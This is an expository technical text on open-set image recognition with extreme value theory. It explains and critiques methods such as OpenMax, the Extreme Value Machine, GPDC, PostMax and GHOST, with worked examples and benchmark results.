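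### The Weibull-calibrated support vector machine

*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) replaces the raw score of a support vector machine (SVM), like the one for dogs, frogs and birds, with a compact abating probability, which falls as a point moves away from the known data. This limits the region classified as dogs. The resulting classifier is the Weibull-calibrated SVM (W-SVM). On its web page, the research group at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) describes it as combining a probability of inclusion, a probability of exclusion and a one-class model.

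For the dog class, the one-class model is trained only on dogs and rules out the class if the new image is too far from them. Otherwise, an ordinary binary SVM scores the image. A Weibull distribution fitted to the scores of dogs near the SVM's boundary gives the probability that the image belongs with the dogs. A second, fitted to the nearest scores on the other side, gives the probability that it does not belong with the other animals. The classifier multiplies the two probabilities and picks the class with the highest product, or labels the image "unknown" if every product is too low. The one-class model is necessary because a raccoon far on the dog side of the boundary can get a high value for both probabilities.

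Jain, Scheirer and Boult (2014) presented the PI-SVM, a less computationally demanding version that uses only the probability of inclusion. Both methods use the Weibull to adjust an already trained classifier, a limitation that Rudd and colleagues set out to remove.

### OpenMax

OpenMax, from Bendale and Boult's 2016 paper, applies extreme value theory to deep networks by replacing the softmax function. It uses the whole vector of logits because an image of a known class should produce a typical pattern across all the classes, not just one high value.

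The preparation uses only training images that the network classified correctly:

1. For each class $j$, average the logit vectors of its images to get a class mean $\mu_j$.
2. Measure the distance from each of those images to $\mu_j$.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution $W_j$ to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest.

For a new image with logits $v_1, \dots, v_K$, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and revises the top $\alpha$ of them (ten in the paper). If class $j$ has rank $i$ and the image lies at distance $d_j$ from its mean, then

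$$\omega_j = 1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,W_j(d_j), \qquad \hat v_j = \omega_j v_j, \qquad \hat v_0 = \sum_j (1-\omega_j)\,v_j$$

Classes below the top $\alpha$ keep $\omega_j = 1$. Whatever the known classes lose goes to the new "unknown" class, number 0, so the total stays the same. Softmax over all $K+1$ values gives the new probabilities. The system rejects the image if "unknown" comes first, or if the winning class falls below a threshold. (The printed formula has $e^{-(\cdot)}$, the probability of belonging, in place of $W_j$. That would spare outliers and penalise typical images, so the version here follows the paper's verbal description.)

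Suppose the cat-dog-horse network receives an image of a fox and outputs logits of 5.0 for dog, 2.0 for cat and 1.5 for horse. The fox is far from the means of both dogs and cats, and $\alpha$ is 3.

| | Dog | Cat | Horse | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | – |
| Softmax probability | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.03 | – |
| $W_j(d_j)$ | 0.99 | 0.99 | no effect | – |
| Factor $(\alpha-i)/\alpha$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |
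| Revised value | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 3.96 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

If the training dogs had been more varied, the same distance might have given $W_{\text{dog}} = 0.27$, and OpenMax would have accepted the fox as a dog with a probability of 0.82. The recalculation also assumes that the largest logits are positive. Multiplying a negative logit by a weight below 1 moves it up towards zero, so with logits of −7.0 for dog, −8.0 for cat and −9.5 for horse, the same weights would raise the probability of "dog" from 0.69 to 0.94.

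Bendale and Boult proved that thresholding the probability of "unknown" limits open space risk in logit space. They kept the threshold on uncertainty partly because unknown classes close to known ones can still be accepted as known.

Fitting a Weibull to the 20 largest distances is only loosely tied to extreme value theory. These distances are values over a high threshold, not minima or block maxima, and for such values the theorem gives a generalized Pareto distribution. Vignotto and Engelke make a similar objection to the Extreme Value Machine. A Weibull may well fit such distances, but as a convenient curve rather than a consequence of the limit laws. In face recognition tests by Scheirer and colleagues, Weibull fits predicted better than general GEV fits, which is a practical argument for using them.

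OpenMax also uses $W_j$ without converting it to an overall rate. If distances are computed for 1,000 images of a class, the 20 largest are the top 2%, and only about 1% of the class exceeds the distance at which $W_j$ is 0.5. A larger tail includes more ordinary images, which probably explains why Bendale and Boult found that increasing the tail size made OpenMax reject more unknown images but, beyond 20, also too many known ones. They chose the tail size by recognition performance on held-out data, not by how well the Weibull fitted.

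*MetaMax* (2022) returns to non-matching scores. It removes the correct class's logit from each training image and fits the Weibull to the highest of the remaining logits. With $N$ images and $K$ classes, this gives $N(K-1)$ values to choose from instead of $N$. But the $K-1$ values from one image are related, so the 9,000 values from 1,000 images and ten classes are not independent observations.

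### When a tail supports extrapolation

All of these methods require choosing where the tail begins. With too few values, the estimated shape and scale are noisy; with too many, the fit includes ordinary values that the limit law does not describe. Engelke and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variance and bias. The usual theory assumes that the number of tail values grows with the sample while their share of it shrinks to zero. Using 20 distances out of 1,000 is in the spirit of that condition, but using half of all the scores is not.

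The amount of extrapolation needed depends on the target error rate. A new draw from a continuous distribution exceeds the largest of $n$ earlier draws with probability $1/(n+1)$. With 100 known images, a threshold set at the most unusual one will therefore reject about 1% of later known images, and a much lower rate requires a threshold beyond anything observed. Gruffaz and colleagues study this problem for cases such as cancer screening, where the aim is to miss almost no true case. When the tail looks exponential and there are 100 positive examples, their rule averages how far the ten largest scores exceed the eleventh, then places the threshold about three times that distance beyond the largest score.

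Their guarantee holds only under demanding conditions. The tail must not be heavy, or the margin may become so wide that the classifier never gives a negative answer. The error of the generalized Pareto approximation must also shrink faster than the probability of being in the tail. The log-normal distribution fails this condition because its maxima converge too slowly. Gruffaz and colleagues admit that such assumptions are difficult and sometimes impossible to check in practice, and offer the theory mainly as motivation for the algorithm. At least as much caution is warranted when a Weibull is fitted to network outputs.

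Engelke and colleagues also assume, more importantly for recognition, that extreme points come from the same distribution as the training data, only from its rarely visited parts. A tail fitted to photographs of dogs can estimate how often another dog will look as odd as a given one. The estimate fails if fog changes how all dogs look, and it does not cover foxes at all. A threshold of 2.93 may reject one dog in 10,000, but it could reject 90% of foxes or 5%, depending on where the network places them. Vignotto and Engelke even say that known classes provide no information about unknown ones, so they warn against tuning a method by treating some known classes as unknown. In their 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues, several of whom helped develop these methods, judged the existing techniques insufficient for unknown inputs, especially with deep networks.

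A tail probability cannot be used as the probability that an image is unknown. Suppose 1 in 1,000 known images and 1 in 10 unknown images lie beyond some distance. If unknown images make up 1% of the input, an image beyond that distance has about a 50% chance of being unknown. If they make up 20%, the chance is 96%. The tail of the known data gives only the 1 in 1,000 figure. OpenMax's probability of "unknown" does not account for the fraction of unknown images that lie beyond the distance or for their share of the input.

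## The Extreme Value Machine and the case against it

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM), which Rudd and colleagues designed for open-world recognition, starts from the distances between training images and other classes, whereas OpenMax starts from the distance between an image and the average of its class. The farther a training image of a dog lies from the nearest cats and horses, the more of the space around it counts as "dog". The EVM needs a neural network only to supply embeddings. Jafarzadeh and colleagues later used the EVM as the basis for several of their rules for assessing batches.

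### A region around each training image

Training deals with one image at a time. For an image $x_i$ of a dog, the steps are:

1. Measure the distance from $x_i$ to every training image $x_j$ of another class and halve it, which gives $m_{ij} = \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert / 2$.
2. Keep the $\tau$ smallest half-distances, where $\tau$ is called the tail size.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution with location 0 to them by maximum likelihood. This gives a scale $\lambda_i$ and a shape $\kappa_i$ for this image alone.

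A half-distance marks where the boundary between two classes would run if $x_j$ were the closest image of another class. Rudd and colleagues fit a whole distribution because the closest image is an accident of sampling, and another training set would have a different one. The fitted Weibull gives the probability that the boundary lies within a given distance of $x_i$. A new image $x'$ is on the dog's side if the boundary lies farther out than $x'$ does, so its probability of inclusion is

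$$\Psi_i(x') = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i - x' \rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right]$$

With shape 4 and scale 2, the inclusion is 0.94 at distance 1, 0.37 at distance 2 and 0.006 at distance 3. A scale of 2 means that the nearest images of other classes are about 4 away, where the inclusion is roughly one in ten million.

If the Weibull fits well, the inclusion at distance $d$ is close to the share of the $\tau$ half-distances that exceed $d$, so it is about 0.5 at their median. A larger $\tau$ widens the region because it brings in images from farther away. The Weibull's shape parameter determines how abruptly the region ends. A value of 1 gives an exponential decline, 2 gives a Gaussian bell curve, and higher values give a flat top with a steep edge. When Rudd and colleagues fixed the shape at 1 or 2 instead of fitting it, the EVM did very badly at open-set recognition of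 letters.

The probability of a class is the highest inclusion among its training images. A new image at distances 1, 2 and 3 from three training images of dogs, with the shape and scale above, gets 0.94 for "dog". The EVM predicts the class with the highest probability, or answers "unknown" if that probability is below a threshold $\delta$. Averaging the $k$ highest inclusions of a class, instead of taking only the highest, raised accuracy by 1–2%. The class probabilities need not add up to 1, so an image far from all the training data gets a value near zero for every class. Softmax cannot do this because its probabilities must add up to 1.

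### Keeping fewer images

A training set of 65,000 images produces 65,000 Weibull distributions, many of them redundant. Rudd and colleagues call an image redundant if another image of its class includes it with a probability of at least $\varsigma$, which they set to 0.5. With shape 4 and scale 2, an image covers every image of its class within a distance of about 1.8. Suppose four images of dogs with that shape and scale lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 7. The image at 1 covers those at 0 and 2, so the model can drop them. It keeps the image at 7 because no other image covers it.

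Finding the smallest set of images that covers a class is a set cover problem, for which no fast exact algorithm is known. The EVM uses a greedy approximation that repeatedly picks the image covering the most images still uncovered. It keeps these picks as the extreme vectors and discards the rest. For a device with limited memory, a binary search over $\varsigma$ finds a value that yields the desired number of extreme vectors.

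The dog at 7 may be a mislabelled wolf, but it stays in the model because nothing else covers it. Rudd and colleagues argue that outliers enter the set late, if at all, and a tight limit on its size would indeed exclude them first. Koch, Liebezeit and colleagues (2022) still found the reduction sensitive to outliers in *Exploring the Open World Using Incremental Extreme Value Machines*. Their alternative sums the inclusion probabilities that each image gives to the rest of its class and keeps the images with the highest totals.

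They compared the two reductions on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and treated half the classes as unknown. The classifier began with two known classes and learned one more at each step, keeping ten extreme vectors per class. The new reduction gave a clearly higher CCR at FPRs of 10% and 1% but made little difference at 0.1%.

The EVM can also learn new classes without retraining from scratch. After people label a batch of rejected images, it fits Weibulls to the new images, using the stored extreme vectors and the rest of the batch as the other classes. It then repeats the reduction on old and new images together. Adding a class of wolves should also shrink the regions around nearby dogs, which requires refitting the Weibulls for those dogs. Koch and colleagues avoid most of this work by storing, for each extreme vector, the distance to the farthest of the $\tau$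 images used in its fit, because a new image beyond that distance cannot change the fit.

Without reduction, their shortcut gives exactly the same model as complete retraining. In a face recognition test, it cut the average training time by a factor of 28. The saving depends on a small tail size. On a set of handwritten digits, only 0.56% of extreme vectors needed refitting when the tail size was 5 and images were added in batches of 5, but 99.5% needed it when both numbers were 250.

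### Letters and photographs

Rudd and colleagues first tested the EVM on a collection of letters, each described by 16 numbers. In each of 20 runs, they picked 15 letters at random as known classes and gradually added the other 11 to the test. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall. The EVM scored slightly below the W-SVM, the best method then available for this test. As more unknown letters appeared, F1 fell less for these two methods than for an ordinary SVM with calibrated probabilities or a nearest-neighbour classifier that also produced probabilities.

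The EVM's advantage over the W-SVM was its smaller size. It kept fewer than half of the training points, while the SVM-based models stored more support vectors than there were training points because several classes kept copies of the same ones. In a version of the test with no unknown letters, the EVM's accuracy was 96% with all the points, about the same with 40% of them, and 92% with 10%.

The second test used photographs from ImageNet and 4,096-dimensional embeddings from AlexNet, an early deep network. The classifier learned 50 classes, then three more groups of 50. After each group, Rudd and colleagues tested it with between 0 and 200 unknown classes mixed in. They mainly compared the EVM with nearest non-outlier (NNO), a method from Bendale and Boult's 2015 paper that rejects an image if it lies too far from every class average. The EVM did much better on both accuracy and F1, and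 its lead grew with the number of classes. A third method, based on density estimation, had processed fewer than 40 images after 24 hours and would have needed about 18 years to finish at that rate.

| Known classes | Training images | Extreme vectors | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64,817 | 16,309 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 129,395 | 35,213 | 0.27 |
| 150 | 194,217 | 52,489 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 255,224 | 74,845 | 0.29 |

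The EVM keeps a small but roughly constant share of the training images, so the model grows with the data. At four bytes per number, the last row takes up about 1.2 gigabytes. NNO compares images with one average per class, 200 in all. The EVM therefore had hundreds of times as many reference points, and some of its lead may come from those rather than from extreme value theory. The ImageNet test did not include a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same stored images, which would have separated the two explanations.

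The EVM's performance also depended on the choice of distance. It performed poorly on the AlexNet embeddings with Euclidean distance, so Rudd and colleagues switched to cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. NNO, however, rejected nearly everything under cosine distance. Rudd and colleagues reported each method with the distance that suited it, which is fair to both, but the theory behind the EVM doesn't determine which distance to use.

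### A tail of half the data

Rudd and colleagues attribute most of the variation in the EVM's performance to the tail size $\tau$ and acknowledge that extreme value theory gives no principled way to choose it. They chose it by cross-class validation, which treats some training classes as unknown and picks the setting that works best. This gave a tail size of 75 for letters, or 0.5% of the training set, and 33,998 for ImageNet, about half of the 64,817 images in the first batch.

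They call this result surprising and counter-intuitive. Their explanation is that a class can have a boundary in far more directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions than in one with 16, so more points count as boundary points. Dividing the tail size by the number of dimensions and then by the number of classes gives 0.17 for ImageNet, and they report 0.17 for letters too. But for letters, a tail size of 75 divided by 16 dimensions and 15 known letters is 0.31. Using all 26 letters gives 0.18.

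Even an exact match between two datasets would be weak evidence, and the explanation does not address the main difficulty, which is that the nearer half of a list of distances is not its tail. The Weibull fit uses one-dimensional distances, however many dimensions the images have. Since inclusion is about 0.5 at the median of the fitted half-distances, the region around a dog extends to about half the distance that encloses the nearest quarter of all images from other classes. That distance measures the dataset's overall spread, and the closest cats have little influence on it. The setting may have worked well because AlexNet embeddings needed wide regions.

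### Four objections

In *Extreme value theory for anomaly detection* (2020), the published version of their 2018 paper, Vignotto and Engelke raise two objections to the EVM's derivation and two to how the classifier behaves.

A Weibull with location 0 implies that no two classes are ever fully separated. If there is a gap between dogs and all other classes, the Weibull should start at a positive half-distance. Starting at 0 probably does little harm in practice, because a Weibull with a high shape parameter can imitate a gap. For example, if half-distances never fall below 3, a Weibull with location 0, scale 3.8 and shape 20 puts less than 1% of its probability below 3. When Jafarzadeh and colleagues restated the EVM, they included a location parameter in the Weibull, which would permit a positive starting point.

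Like OpenMax, the EVM fits a Weibull to a whole tail, although in theory a tail should follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Suppose the chance of a half-distance below $d$ shrinks like $d^4$ near zero, and the 75 smallest half-distances reach up to 2. By the limit theorem, the smallest follows a Weibull with shape 4 and scale 0.68. A maximum-likelihood Weibull fit to all 75 has a shape of about 6.5 and a scale of about 1.7, which makes the region two and a half times too wide. The error shrinks as the dimension grows, and if the chance shrinks like $d^{16}$, the region is only about a quarter too wide.

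**The threshold.** A statistician would normally choose $\delta$ so that the test rejects a known image with some fixed probability, such as 5%. Rudd and colleagues give no procedure for this. A $\delta$ of 0.05 does not mean that the EVM rejects 5% of known images, because inclusion describes where other classes lie and not how far dogs stray from one another. For the letter test they used a formula from earlier work,

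$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,C_T}{C_R+C_E}}\right)$$

where $C_T$ is the number of classes in training, $C_R$ the number to be recognised and $C_E$ the number in the test. With 15 known letters and all 11 unknown ones, $\delta$ is 0.07. With no unknown letters it is 0, and the EVM rejects nothing. The formula therefore requires the number of unknown classes, which nobody knows in operation.

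Vignotto and Engelke consider the most important objection to be that the EVM accepts points too far from a class when that class is distant from the others. Suppose dogs, cats and horses lie about 4 apart, which gives them a scale of 2, while sharks lie 20 away from all of them and get a scale of 10. A dolphin, an unknown class, lies 5 from the nearest shark. With shape 4, its inclusion is $\exp(-(5/10)^4) = 0.94$, so the EVM classifies it as a shark with high confidence. At the same distance from a dog, its inclusion would be practically zero. With $\delta$ at 0.3, the EVM accepts points up to 10.5 from a shark but only 2.1 from a dog.

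The training sharks might all lie within a distance of 1 of each other, which would make an image at distance 5 very unusual for a shark. The EVM cannot account for this because its fit uses only distances to other classes. We cannot infer that dolphins are far from sharks just because dogs are.

To demonstrate the problem, Vignotto and Engelke drew 600 training points from three normal distributions in the plane. They placed a fourth, unknown class well apart from these three, but closer to one of them than the three were to each other. The EVM reached an AUROC of 0.853, although the task is easy to solve by eye.

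### Two detectors that ignore the class labels

Vignotto and Engelke propose two replacements. Both pool all the known classes into one and compare a new image with its nearest training images, so the distances between known classes no longer set the size of any region. Neither identifies which class an image belongs to, so an operator who needs the class has to add an ordinary classifier for the images that these methods accept as known.

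The GPD classifier (GPDC), named after the generalized Pareto distribution, examines how the distances from the new image to the training images begin. If the new image lies among the training data, the distances start near zero and grow in a pattern that depends on the dimension $p$. If it lies outside, they start at some positive value and are all relatively similar. Let $D_{(1)} \le D_{(2)} \le \dots$ be the sorted distances. The GPDC computes

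$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{D_{(i)}}{D_{(k+1)}}$$

As the training set grows, with $k$ growing more slowly, $\hat\xi$ approaches $-1/p$ for an image inside the region the training data occupies and 0 for an image outside it. A small example uses two dimensions ($p = 2$) and $k = 4$, which is too small for real use. If the five nearest training images are at distances 1.0, 1.4, 1.7, 2.0 and 2.2, then $p\hat\xi$ is −0.80, fairly close to −1. If each distance is 10 larger, $p\hat\xi$ is −0.11, and the GPDC rejects the image as unknown.

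An image that passes this test may still lie where training data is very sparse. The GPDC also estimates the radius of the ball around the image that contains a fraction $1/n$ of the training distribution, where $n$ is the number of training images. The estimate is $D_{(k+1)}\,k^{\hat\xi}$, which is 1.3 for the first set of distances and 11.3 for the second. The GPDC rejects the image if the radius exceeds a threshold, because a large radius means a low density.

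Vignotto and Engelke set the two thresholds by treating each training image in turn as if it were new and recording both statistics. They choose the thresholds so that the two tests together reject at most a set share of the training images, such as 5%. This gives the control over false rejections that they find lacking in the EVM, but only across all classes combined. If sharks make up 3% of the training images and are more scattered than the other classes, the GPDC could reject most of them and still stay within the 5% limit. In their 2018 version, Vignotto and Engelke suggest training a separate GPDC for each class when one class dominates, and rejecting an image only if every GPDC rejects it.

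The GEV classifier (GEVC) is simpler and has no tail size to choose. It finds the distance from every training image to its nearest neighbour and fits a generalized extreme value distribution to the negatives of these distances. It rejects a new image if a nearest-neighbour distance at least as large as that image's would be too rare under the fit. Suppose the fit implies that the distances follow a Weibull distribution with shape 2 and scale 1. With a false rejection rate of 5%, the GEVC rejects any image more than 1.73 away from its nearest training image, including the dolphin at distance 5. Vignotto and Engelke call this method more heuristic because the limit theorem covers distances from a fixed point, while here the point also varies.

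In the test with four classes in the plane, the GPDC had an AUROC of 0.997 and the GEVC 0.999. On the letters, the GPDC did best and the GEVC was competitive with the EVM. All three outperformed two standard detectors, a one-class SVM and Isolation Forest. The letter test provides little evidence about the value of controlling false rejections, because Vignotto and Engelke set its thresholds with Rudd and colleagues' formula. Their F-measure also counted only the detection of unknown letters, whereas the EVM has to name the known ones as well.

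Their third test used medical records with 21 measurements per patient. Healthy people were the only known class, and people with an underactive thyroid were unknown. The EVM could not be used because it measures distances to other known classes, and there were none.

| Method | AUROC on thyroid data |
|---|---|
| GPDC | 0.931 |
| One-class SVM | 0.912 |
| GEVC | 0.897 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.760 |

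Vignotto and Engelke reported results for the GPDC with the best of five tail sizes and for the one-class SVM with its best settings, so both figures are somewhat optimistic. The GEVC had no settings to tune.

None of these tests used images or network embeddings, which the paper leaves to future work. The first GPDC test relies on small differences when the dimension is high. In 50 dimensions, the 23rd-nearest training image to a typical known image is only about 6% farther away than the nearest. And if an unknown class overlaps with the known ones, $\hat\xi$ need not approach 0. The 2026 review by Engelke and colleagues still describes the convergence to 0 only for anomalies whose distribution does not overlap with the training data. The review also repeats that the EVM has theoretical shortcomings, but this is not independent support because Engelke is an author of both papers.

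### Replies and repairs

The objections about the endpoint and the limit theorem weaken the derivation more than the classifier. Rudd and colleagues claim that the inclusion function is more than "a mathematically convenient choice", which is hard to defend, especially when the tail contains half the data. But the function can still work if it is only convenient, because it falls smoothly with distance, adapts its width to each training image and limits open space risk, and none of these properties requires the theorem. The letter results also do not depend on whether the Weibull is the correct limit.

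Vignotto and Engelke understate the case for the EVM's threshold. They mention only the formula, but Rudd and colleagues chose $\delta$ for ImageNet by cross-class validation, from values between 0.05 and 0.30. This balances false rejections against false acceptances, whereas a fixed false rejection rate controls only the former.

Vignotto and Engelke's warning against tuning on held-out known classes seems too strong. If a system knows 15 letters, its responses to three letters held out of training are reasonable evidence of how it will respond to the other 11, but poor evidence of how it will respond to Chinese characters or a photograph of a kettle. Cross-class validation relies on the assumption that unknown classes are spaced like the known ones, and the EVM's method of sizing its regions relies on the same assumption. Where the assumption is false, as with the dolphin, the validation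 is likely to miss the failure.

An operator can also fix the EVM's false rejection rate without changing the method, by holding out 1,000 images of known classes, scoring them, and setting $\delta$ so that 50 of them fall below it. This does not help with the distant class, though, because the dolphin's score of 0.94 is higher than the scores of many dogs.

A separate threshold for each class would help. Suppose 95% of the held-out sharks lie within 1.5 of a training shark. With shape 4 and scale 10, those sharks all score about 0.9995 or higher, and a threshold of 0.9995 rejects the dolphin. But if all the training sharks have the same shape and scale, this threshold is equivalent to rejecting anything more than 1.5 from the nearest training shark. The distances to other classes and the Weibull then no longer affect the decision, and the method is close to a GEVC for sharks alone.

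A repair that keeps more of the EVM is to add training images that belong to none of the known classes. If the training set contains enough whales and rays at a distance of about 6 from the sharks, the scale for sharks falls from 10 to about 3, and the dolphin's inclusion drops from 0.94 to 0.0004. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) did something similar with faces. The system had to recognise 602 people. Its training set also had one image each of 1,070 other people it was supposed to ignore, and the EVM measured distances to these images as well. The test included more than 4,000 people who were not in the training set.

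They also made the factor of one half in the half-distances adjustable and settled on 0.7, although the derivation depends on the boundary being halfway. This change widens every region by 40%, so with shape 4 and an original scale of 2, the inclusion at distance 2 rises from 0.37 to 0.77. With much larger factors, many strangers got a probability of exactly 1 of matching someone on the list, so no threshold could achieve a low FPR.

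The EVM did better than a plain threshold on cosine similarity at almost every FPR. Against strangers, it also did better than linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that learns a projection to separate the people in the training set, at low FPRs, but worse at higher ones. For lack of data, Günther and colleagues compared settings on the test images, but they report that the choice made little difference. At an FPR of 1%, the EVM correctly identified only about 60% of the images of known people. In Günther and colleagues' example, an airport camera that checks 100 people a minute against a list of criminals would raise about one false alarm every minute and miss 40% of the criminals.

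## Whether modelling extremes helps to detect unfamiliar images

The EVM beat a plain cosine threshold on faces, but this doesn't show how much the Weibull contributed. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2022) argued in *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* that networks with higher accuracy on known classes also reject unknown classes better, and that a threshold on a strong network's highest logit is enough without a specialised method. Such a threshold can reject an image whose logits are low for every class, even if softmax gives one class a high probability.

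### Tail models against plain thresholds

Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues compared these options on parts of ImageNet in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*. In their first test, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown classes are things unlike dogs, such as devices, vehicles and food. In their hardest test, known and unknown classes come from the same broad groups. The table gives results for a standard network, ResNet-50, trained only on known classes.

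| Score | AUROC, distant unknowns | CCR at 1% FPR, distant | AUROC, similar unknowns | CCR at 10% FPR, similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.881 | 31.9% | 0.801 | 54.0% |
| Highest logit | 0.969 | 50.3% | 0.836 | 51.9% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 55.4% | 0.810 | 54.6% |
| EVM | 0.916 | 30.7% | 0.815 | 52.4% |

The highest logit has the best AUROC in both tests, which seems to support Vaze and colleagues, but the order changes at strict thresholds. When only 0.1% of the distant unknown images are accepted as known, OpenMax classifies 27.9% of known images correctly, compared with 14.2% for the highest logit, 7.7% for softmax and 4.1% for the EVM. With similar unknowns, the four scores are within three points of one another at an FPR of 10%, and Bisgin and colleagues conclude that nothing they tried reasonably improves on softmax there. This slightly understates the benefit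 of the highest logit, which reaches a CCR of 21.1% at an FPR of 1%, a level that no softmax threshold can reach.

OpenMax clearly helps when the unknown classes are distant, but it is doubtful that modelling the tail is the reason. Bisgin and colleagues chose OpenMax's tail size on validation images, and for this network the best value was 1,000 distances per class in the first test and 750 in the hardest. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class, so the "tail" held more than half of each class, and the Weibull mostly described how far ordinary dog images lie from the average for their class. OpenMax's advantage may come simply from comparing an image with the average of its class.

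The EVM gained nothing over softmax on distant unknowns at strict thresholds, and retraining the network with images of negative classes made it worse. Bisgin and colleagues used negative classes such as other four-legged animals, and trained the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when shown them. At an FPR of 1% on distant unknowns, OpenMax's CCR rose to 58.6%, while the EVM's fell to 3.1%. They attribute the EVM's result to its reliance on distances between known classes to predict where unknown classes will lie, which may be too difficult in general. They had also tuned the EVM's settings on the negative classes, which were deliberately unlike the unknown ones.

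### Dividing by the length of the embedding

Terrance Boult, one of the EVM's designers, moved on to other methods with several colleagues. In the first of these, Cruz and colleagues kept extreme value theory but left OpenMax and the EVM out of their comparisons as "much worse". Their method, PostMax, divides the highest logit by the length (magnitude) of the embedding $\varphi(x)$:

$$\ell(x) = \frac{\max_c z_c(x)}{\lVert \varphi(x) \rVert}$$

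It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to $\ell$ for all correctly classified training images and scores a new image by the cumulative probability of its $\ell$ under that fit.

Dividing the logits by the embedding's length helps if unknown images have longer embeddings, as Cruz and colleagues found in several large networks trained on ImageNet. For one class, the average length was about 3.5 for real members and between 5.3 and 5.9 for unknown images that the network assigned to it. Suppose an image of a dog (a known class) gets a logit of 9.2 with an embedding of length 3.5, and an image of a fox (an unknown class) gets 9.4 with a length of 5.5. The raw logits rank the fox above the dog, but after the division the dog has 2.6 and the fox 1.7.

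The Pareto distribution cannot account for any improvement in these tests. AUROC and the CCR at a given FPR depend only on the order of the images. A cumulative probability never falls as $\ell$ rises, so it preserves that order, apart from possible ties at the ends of the curve. The fit also uses every correctly classified training image, not just a tail. It does make the scores easier to interpret. If the fit is good, a score of 0.05 means that about 5% of those training images have a lower $\ell$. However, with more than a million training images, one could get the same number by counting.

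Cruz and colleagues also changed how to compare methods. Choosing a threshold on the test images relies on unknown classes that nobody has seen yet, so their measure, Operational Open-Set Accuracy (OOSA), requires a decision in advance:

1. Collect validation images of known classes and a surrogate set of unknown ones.
2. Find the threshold $\theta^*$ that gives the highest open-set accuracy on them.
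3. Keep $\theta^*$ fixed and measure open-set accuracy on new known images and on unknown images from other collections.

In the main test, PostMax had the highest OOSA on all seven collections of unknown images with both networks. With one of the networks, Hiera-H, it led softmax by 0.001 to 0.078. Softmax scored higher than the highest logit on all seven collections with Hiera-H, so the advice to threshold logits does not hold for every network and measure.

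In a second test, Cruz and colleagues set the threshold using an easy surrogate set and then tested on a hard one, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's. On Hiera-H, PostMax ranked the images better than softmax, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.73, but its OOSA, measured at the fixed threshold, was lower, at 0.634 against 0.673. The threshold set on the easy unknowns did not suit the hard ones, and this mismatch hurt PostMax more than softmax.

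### Class averages instead of tails

Rabinowitz and colleagues gave up extreme value theory in GHOST, the Gaussian Hypothesis Open-Set Technique. They report three difficulties with using the older methods. A Weibull distribution fitted to a few extreme images is sensitive to outliers and wrong labels, and a single bad example can dominate the fit. The settings take a lot of effort to tune. The older methods also reduce a high-dimensional embedding to one distance, usually Euclidean or cosine, before any statistical modelling.

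GHOST computes a mean $\mu_{k,d}$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_{k,d}$ for every class $k$ and every dimension $d$ of the embedding, using correctly classified training images. For a new image with predicted class $k$, it adds up the deviations and divides the logit by the total:

$$s = \sum_{d} \frac{|\varphi_d - \mu_{k,d}|}{\sigma_{k,d}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{z_k}{s}$$

For example, an embedding might have three dimensions, in which dogs have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.2 and 1. A dog at (2.5, 1.1, −0.5) has $s = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$, and with a logit of 8 it scores 4. A fox at (2.5, 2.0, 1.5) has $s = 1 + 5 + 1.5 = 7.5$, and with a logit of 9 it scores 1.2. Most of the difference in $s$ comes from the second dimension, which gets more weight because dogs hardly vary in it. Euclidean distance would weight all three dimensions equally.

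The formula relies less on the Gaussian distribution than the name suggests. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains squared deviations, whereas $s$ adds absolute ones, and $s$ makes sense for any distribution with a mean and a spread. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether the values are Gaussian, the tests rejected this for 2.8% of the 1.28 million combinations of class and dimension in one network, and for 8.3% in an older one, DenseNet-121. These departures are probably real, because the researchers had applied a correction designed to make even one false rejection unlikely, although they regard the 2.8% as what one would expect by chance. The departures may not matter much, since the method doesn't need exact normality to work.

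On NINCO, a collection built to contain no ImageNet objects, GHOST reached an AUROC of 0.91 with a large transformer, compared with 0.83 for softmax and 0.79 for the highest logit. At thresholds that kept 95% of the network's ordinary accuracy on known classes, softmax accepted 51% of the NINCO images and GHOST accepted 35%. GHOST's CCR also varied less between classes, with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.36 times the average at an FPR of 10%, roughly half the ratio for softmax.

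Other methods do better than GHOST in some cases. A nearest-neighbour score, which measures distance to the training images without fitting any distribution, had an AUROC of 0.86 against GHOST's 0.84 on an easy collection, but only 0.70 against 0.81 on its harder companion. With DenseNet-121, the highest logit did better than GHOST on the easy collection, and with a different network, softmax did slightly better on photographs of places. DenseNet-121's embeddings looked the least Gaussian, but it was also the least accurate of the four networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues examined, so it is hard to say which explains GHOST's weaker results.

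In *COSTARR*, the same group (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) then studied the information that a logit leaves out. A logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's values, so a weight close to zero hides whatever the embedding contains in that dimension. They call this attenuation. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 and 0.05, a typical dog has the embedding (4, 1), and a fox has (4, 10). Their "dog" logits are 8.05 and 8.5, which differ little even though the fox's second value is ten times the typical dog's.

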